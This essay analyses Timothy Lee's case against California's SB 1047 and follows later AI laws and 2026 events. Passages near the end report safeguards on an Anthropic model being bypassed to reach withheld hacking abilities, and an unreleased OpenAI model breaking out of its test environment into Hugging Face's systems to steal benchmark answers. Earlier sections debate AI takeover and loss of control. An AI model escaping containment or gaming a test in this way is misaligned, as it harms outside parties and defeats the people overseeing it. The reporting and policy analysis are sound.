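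These examples show that a model often cannot tell good uses from bad ones, but not that models have no dangerous properties of their own. Without knowing who will use a model, a developer can test whether it can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid. Unlike a chip, which does nothing until someone writes software for it, a trained model already contains many of the skills that make it useful or dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for a few exceptions to their rule and wrote mainly about deliberate misuse. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions belong at the model level and others at the system level, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

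Lee's claim that "nobody ships a bare AI model to consumers" is also awkward in a defense of open weights. Meta publishes bare models for anyone to download, and the person who builds a system around one may be a criminal working at home. Chips are an imperfect example too, because in 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, using thresholds for the chips' performance.

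### Where Lee and Newsom disagreed

Lee quoted Newsom's complaint about deployment approvingly. Both thought a law should distinguish between a model that summarizes emails and one that makes medical decisions.

Newsom's and Lee's other reasons support different policies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, as Newsom wrote, the obvious remedy is to regulate more models. Lee's argument would exempt a model of any size until someone built a product with it. Newsom also asked his experts to analyze "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks", which assumes that researchers can learn something useful by studying the models themselves. But Lee thought the question of whether a model is dangerous was "simply too vague to produce a meaningful answer."

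Newsom and Lee also differed on how serious the danger was. Newsom wrote as if he accepted Wiener's concern about catastrophes and rejected only his method. Lee's choice of method depended on his doubts about the largest of those catastrophes.

### Lee's doubts about existential risk

In the comments on Understanding AI, a reader wrote that regulating systems is fine if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that governments should regulate its components "more like fissile material" if it might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Lee replied, "Yes that is the argument." He said he would probably favor "something much stronger than SB 1047" if he thought AI could be that dangerous. But he had spent much of the previous 18 months studying the arguments for existential risk and did not find them convincing.

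The chip analogy is therefore not enough to show that governments should regulate systems instead of models. Uranium is also a general-purpose component, usable in a power station or a bomb, and governments control it long before anyone builds either. Lee's conclusion depends on how much harm he expects AI to do, and he referred readers to two of his earlier articles on that subject.

*Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, which Lee published in Understanding AI in August 2024, mainly criticized a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that scenario, an AI repeatedly designs better versions of itself until it vastly exceeds human intelligence within days or even minutes. Lee thought this loop had already started and was turning out to be gradual. He counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 that described using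 Llama models to filter or generate training data. Yet the paper credited 736 people, up from about 170 for Llama 2. Lee thought AI might soon write 80 or even 95 percent of the code for its successors, but he expected people to go on overseeing the work for many years.

One reader answered that self-improvement would take over only once AI had removed the last few human bottlenecks. Meta's growing staff shows only that those bottlenecks still existed in 2024, so it is not evidence against the reader's claim.

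Lee also doubted that a single AI could take control of the world. A company gets the most value from a new model by running many copies for different customers, so people threatened by one AI could ask another for help. He compared this to chess, where a person who loses badly to a computer can play on roughly equal terms by using a computer too.

Hendrycks and the writer Holden Karnofsky feared a slower loss of control, in which billions of AI systems gradually become richer and more powerful than humans. Lee replied that useful AI does not need broad goals of its own. Waymo's driving software can decide to steer around a parked vehicle, but it does not decide which customers to pick up or what to charge them. He expected people to keep the strategic decisions and leave the tactical ones to AI. The reader who raised the bottlenecks thought competition would prevent this, since a company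 or army run by AI would defeat one that waited for human approval. Lee's division works well for a taxi ride but is harder to maintain in a war, where a commander who stops to review the AI's plan may lose to one who does not.

Lee's other article explained why he does not fear superintelligent AI, focusing on the limits of intelligence. Much of the knowledge that an AI would need to gain power is scattered across companies and individuals, and workers could not put some of it into words. In replies to Understanding AI readers, Lee added that a million AIs might design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. He also thought an AI would be bad at persuading people to help it take over, because it would start with no friends and could not meet anyone face to face.

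In a long rebuttal in the same comments, one reader pointed out that engineers build new skyscrapers without first watching several prototypes collapse, so good models of the world can replace a lot of testing. The reader also argued that even a 1 percent chance of human extinction would mean about 80 million expected deaths, and that space agencies track asteroids with a far smaller chance of hitting the Earth. The second objection is harder for Lee because his arguments make a takeover seem less likely, but a legislator would need to know how much less likely before deciding that no precautions are justified.

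Lee returned to the subject in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an Understanding AI review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He now called people who thought superhuman AI was too far away to worry about "too complacent", but he still doubted that such an AI could gain enough power to kill everyone. He noted that brilliant scientists helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because they controlled the resources. Lee thought the important question was whether the best AI would become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

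### Misuse and released weights

All three articles are about AI taking power for itself, but a terrorist with a capable model does not need it to have goals or to outwit every other AI. Lee's point about physical experiments applies to a would-be bioterrorist, who still has to grow and spread a pathogen. His point about rival AIs applies less well, because an AI that advises the victims cannot undo an outbreak.

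One of Lee's readers made this objection by imagining that North Korea fine-tunes Llama 5, then a hypothetical future model, and runs millions of copies to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Rules about hiring software and medical apps would not stop this. Scott Alexander made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, asking whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations.

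The reader who had mentioned fissile material worried that regulators would act too late. Open-weight models are easy to copy, modify and hide, so by the time a regulator finds a dangerous system, the model inside it may be impossible to recall. Closed models can also leak. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their weights from theft before they had a product to sell, and a law that applied only to finished products would have no obvious way to require this.

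SB 1047 could not have stopped North Korea from training its own model or using one from a country outside California's reach. The bill would have helped only if American open-weight models were better than the alternatives. By Lee's own account they were, since in July he had called Llama 3.1 by far the most powerful open-weight model yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered a better reply than Lee did by proposing to put defenses where attackers strike. Email filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Power companies can fix weaknesses in their software, and DNA synthesis laboratories can screen orders. These measures work against North Korea as well as against a careless startup. But they take time to build, so Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outside experts to test what attackers could do with the most advanced AI and warn defenders early. That means studying what models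 can do before anyone has built a harmful product with them.

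## How later state laws and events bear on Lee's judgments

### Deepfake laws

Lee wanted lawmakers to write rules for particular products and uses. States were already writing such laws for deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of people. Understanding AI ran two guest articles on those laws in 2024, and their complaints overlap with Lee's.

In *States are racing ahead of Congress to regulate deepfakes*, Guo counted at least 15 states with deepfake laws by March 2024, nearly all aimed at pornography or politics. Texas had made it a crime to publish deceptive deepfake videos within 30 days of an election, while Utah only required labels. Guo disliked the patchwork of state laws but approved of targeting particular uses. It is legal to Photoshop a friend's face onto a joke picture, and he thought banning the same joke made with AI would restrict free speech.

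Dean Ball wrote the other article, *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, about AB 3211, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. He objected that the bill had no size threshold. Every generative AI system would have had to put watermarks in its output, so a graduate student with a small model of DNA sequences would have had to watermark DNA. Developers would also have had to keep a public database of digital fingerprints for any potentially deceptive output. Ball thought compliance might be impossible for developers of open-weight models, who can't see what users generate.

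This is the same objection Lee made to SB 1047, that legislators wrote rules with companies that run models on their own servers in mind and applied them to companies that don't. But AB 3211 is also a problem for Lee's later advice, because the bill regulated "systems" and never mentioned models. It left "AI system" undefined, and Ball feared that it would force Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, to remove most of its generative models. AB 3211 failed, but in 2025 Newsom signed another Wicks bill, AB 853, which included a narrower rule against knowingly hosting downloadable systems that do not mark their output as AI-generated. That rule is due to start in 2027.

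Laws against specific uses of AI have spread quickly. The number of states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). These laws also face legal limits. Courts struck down AB 2655, a California law that made large platforms block or remove deceptive election deepfakes. The law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Reason Foundation's *California can protect against defamatory deepfakes without chilling speech*.

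### From the veto to SB 53

The expert group that Newsom set up on the day of the veto published its report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report incidents and open their models to outside evaluation, and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener built these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called SB 53 a "pared-back successor" in *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

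| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOPs and over $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 FLOPs; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Release of a risky model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
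| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Copies that others modify | Original developer responsible, up to a limit | No such responsibility |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum main penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

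SB 53 still regulates the developers of large models, which Lee had advised against. Its duties apply whether the model ends up in a chatbot or a medical device, and some apply before there is a product. For example, large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes the covered risks as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits by itself, and loss of control.

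However, the law dropped almost everything that Lee thought would frighten Meta's lawyers. A developer that publishes its weights does not have to give assurances about what other people do with them. Its safety plan must cover protection against theft only for unreleased weights, so publishing them is not a breach. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

SB 53 also casts doubt on one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. SB 53 does more to address his complaint about missing evidence. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described its disclosure rules as "evidence-generating", meaning that regulators can learn from the disclosures before deciding whether to demand more.

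SB 53's obvious weakness is that companies write their own plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow them, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation worried in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the quarterly risk summaries would turn into box-ticking. It also expected the computing threshold to go out of date, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance often halves every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-FLOP model with an eighth of the computing.

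The revenue test moved the law closer to a third option, regulating the company, which Lee had not considered. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). They agreed with Lee that the single model is a poor target for regulation, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. But they thought rules on uses could be "just as onerous" as rules on models, and often much more so, because the cost of compliance deters customers from using AI.

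### New York, and a return to audits

Newsom hoped other states would copy SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reported that he called it a blueprint while New York was considering its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version New York's legislature passed was closer to SB 1047 and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and made the bill similar to California's law. She signed it in December 2025. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and set higher fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

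Two governors therefore accepted rules for frontier developers but not a ban on risky releases. This supports Lee's view that the ban was the hardest part of SB 1047 to defend, at least politically.

In 2026, California returned to the verification problem with two laws on independent AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 began as a plan for the state to register AI auditors and set standards for their conduct. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let approved private bodies certify both models and applications, so lawmakers would not have had to choose between regulating models and regulating systems. It would also have rewarded good practice by giving developers of certified products some protection in lawsuits, whereas SB 1047 had used the threat of liability.

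### Federal efforts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws have spent much of the time since the veto trying to get the federal government to override those laws, which is called preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill, and Congress later declined to put a similar one in the annual defense bill.

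President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". The law firm Cooley pointed out in *Showdown* that the order did not itself preempt any state laws. One likely basis for a challenge is the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from favoring their own businesses or placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. The Institute for Law & AI predicted that the best-known state laws on frontier AI safety would survive such a challenge.

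Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the 11 bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September.

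The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that Trahan now wanted "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her chances there. For now, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

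All of these federal bills would regulate developers of advanced models. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the state law that was weakened most, was closer to what Lee had recommended. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and aimed to prevent discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would partly preempt laws like it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reported.

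Colorado's experience doesn't prove Lee wrong about which rules are best. SB 53 survived partly because it requires little and applies to few companies. But a rule on AI used in hiring affects thousands of employers, and Lee had said little about how lawmakers would overcome their opposition.

### Training costs and open weights

Lee's July 2024 argument depended on whether companies would spend more than $100 million to train a model and still give it away. Companies soon spent that much. SB 1047 would easily have covered Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5×10^26 FLOPs and cost about $490 million, or $98 million per 10^26 FLOPs, almost exactly the price Lee had assumed.

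By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, one of the best open-weight models, with an estimated 3 percent of the computation in the bill's threshold. It released the model's weights in December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The computation estimate uses the standard approximation 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOPs.

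Lee had presented cheap training and expensive training as alternative futures, but both happened. Proprietary models came to cost far more than $100 million to train. Open models were cheap enough that, at least in 2025, the bill would have been as "toothless" for them as Lee feared in his cheap-training scenario.

Meta changed its approach to releasing model weights even without SB 1047. In April 2025, it released the weights of two Llama 4 models but held back the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training, and then postponed it. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's published figures imply that training Behemoth would have taken about 5×10^25 FLOPs, half of SB 1047's threshold. Lee's argument would lead one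 to worry about this model, but it was too small for the bill to cover, and Meta held it back for other reasons. A liability law might still have made Meta more cautious, but commercial and technical problems were enough to delay the release.

Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models. In December 2026, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka reported in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among these models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Lee had worried that SB 1047 would leave startups to choose between strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones. The bill was vetoed, and the strongest models are still proprietary, but the best open ones are only months behind. California could have done little about companies in Beijing, except where they did business in the state.

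### Safety work on the weights themselves

Two open-weight releases have tested the claim that safety is not a property of models. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking. Even then it did not reach the level that OpenAI classified as high risk, and the company published the weights. Scott Alexander read SB 1047 as requiring roughly this kind of test, which a developer could run without knowing who would download the model.

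Moonshot went further by removing cyberattack material from its model's training data, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills". The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot released the weights on November 4. Restoring missing knowledge is harder for a user than removing a refusal, because the user has to find the material and train the model on it.

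But the filtering had only a modest effect. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, and K3.1 Pro still gained 48 points over it, more than four-fifths of the 57.5 it would have gained without filtering. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary skill with software, which no developer wants to remove. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. However, Moonshot did make its model measurably less dangerous without knowing what anyone would build with it, which weakens Lee's stronger claim about chips.

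### Washington starts approving models

In February 2025, Lee summed up the political mood with the title *The world is giving up on AI safety* (Lee, 2025). Sixteen months later, the Trump administration forced two of the most capable AI models off the market.

Lee covered the shutdown of two Anthropic models in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Anthropic released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Amazon reportedly found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and reach some of the hacking abilities Anthropic had withheld from the public. Three days after the release, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut the models off for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the bypass was narrow and less serious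 than one that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills.

Earlier that month, the White House had issued an order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios noted in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026) reports that OpenAI then held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, on the same day officials told Anthropic they would relax the controls on Mythos. Lee titled his next article on the subject *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress likewise called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only.

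This is much stricter than SB 1047, which would have left the decision to release a model with its developer. It also regulates models based on what they can do once their safeguards fail. Lee had called the question of whether a model is dangerous too vague to answer. The dispute between Amodei and the government partly supports his view, because they agreed that a bypass existed but disagreed about how much it mattered. Officials acted anyway, without the published protocols and test records that SB 1047 would have required. A written standard might have given both sides a basis for their arguments.

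In July, an unreleased OpenAI model caused harm before it was part of any product. The company was testing the model's hacking skills with the safeguards turned off. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. A law on finished products would not have covered this incident. SB 1047 would have required a report if the model's behavior demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 might not have required one, because most of its categories of reportable incident involve death or injury.

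Lee responded in the subtitle of Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark* that organizations "need to move quickly to patch vulnerabilities". This is consistent with his 2024 argument that defenders would benefit from capable models too. Willison drew the related lesson that unequal access to the best models was making software harder to secure.

Lee has paid less attention to the state laws that followed SB 1047. Of the articles Understanding AI (2026) listed from June to early August, two were about federal control of models and none was about SB 53 or preemption. His view of AI risk had changed only slightly by the time he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.
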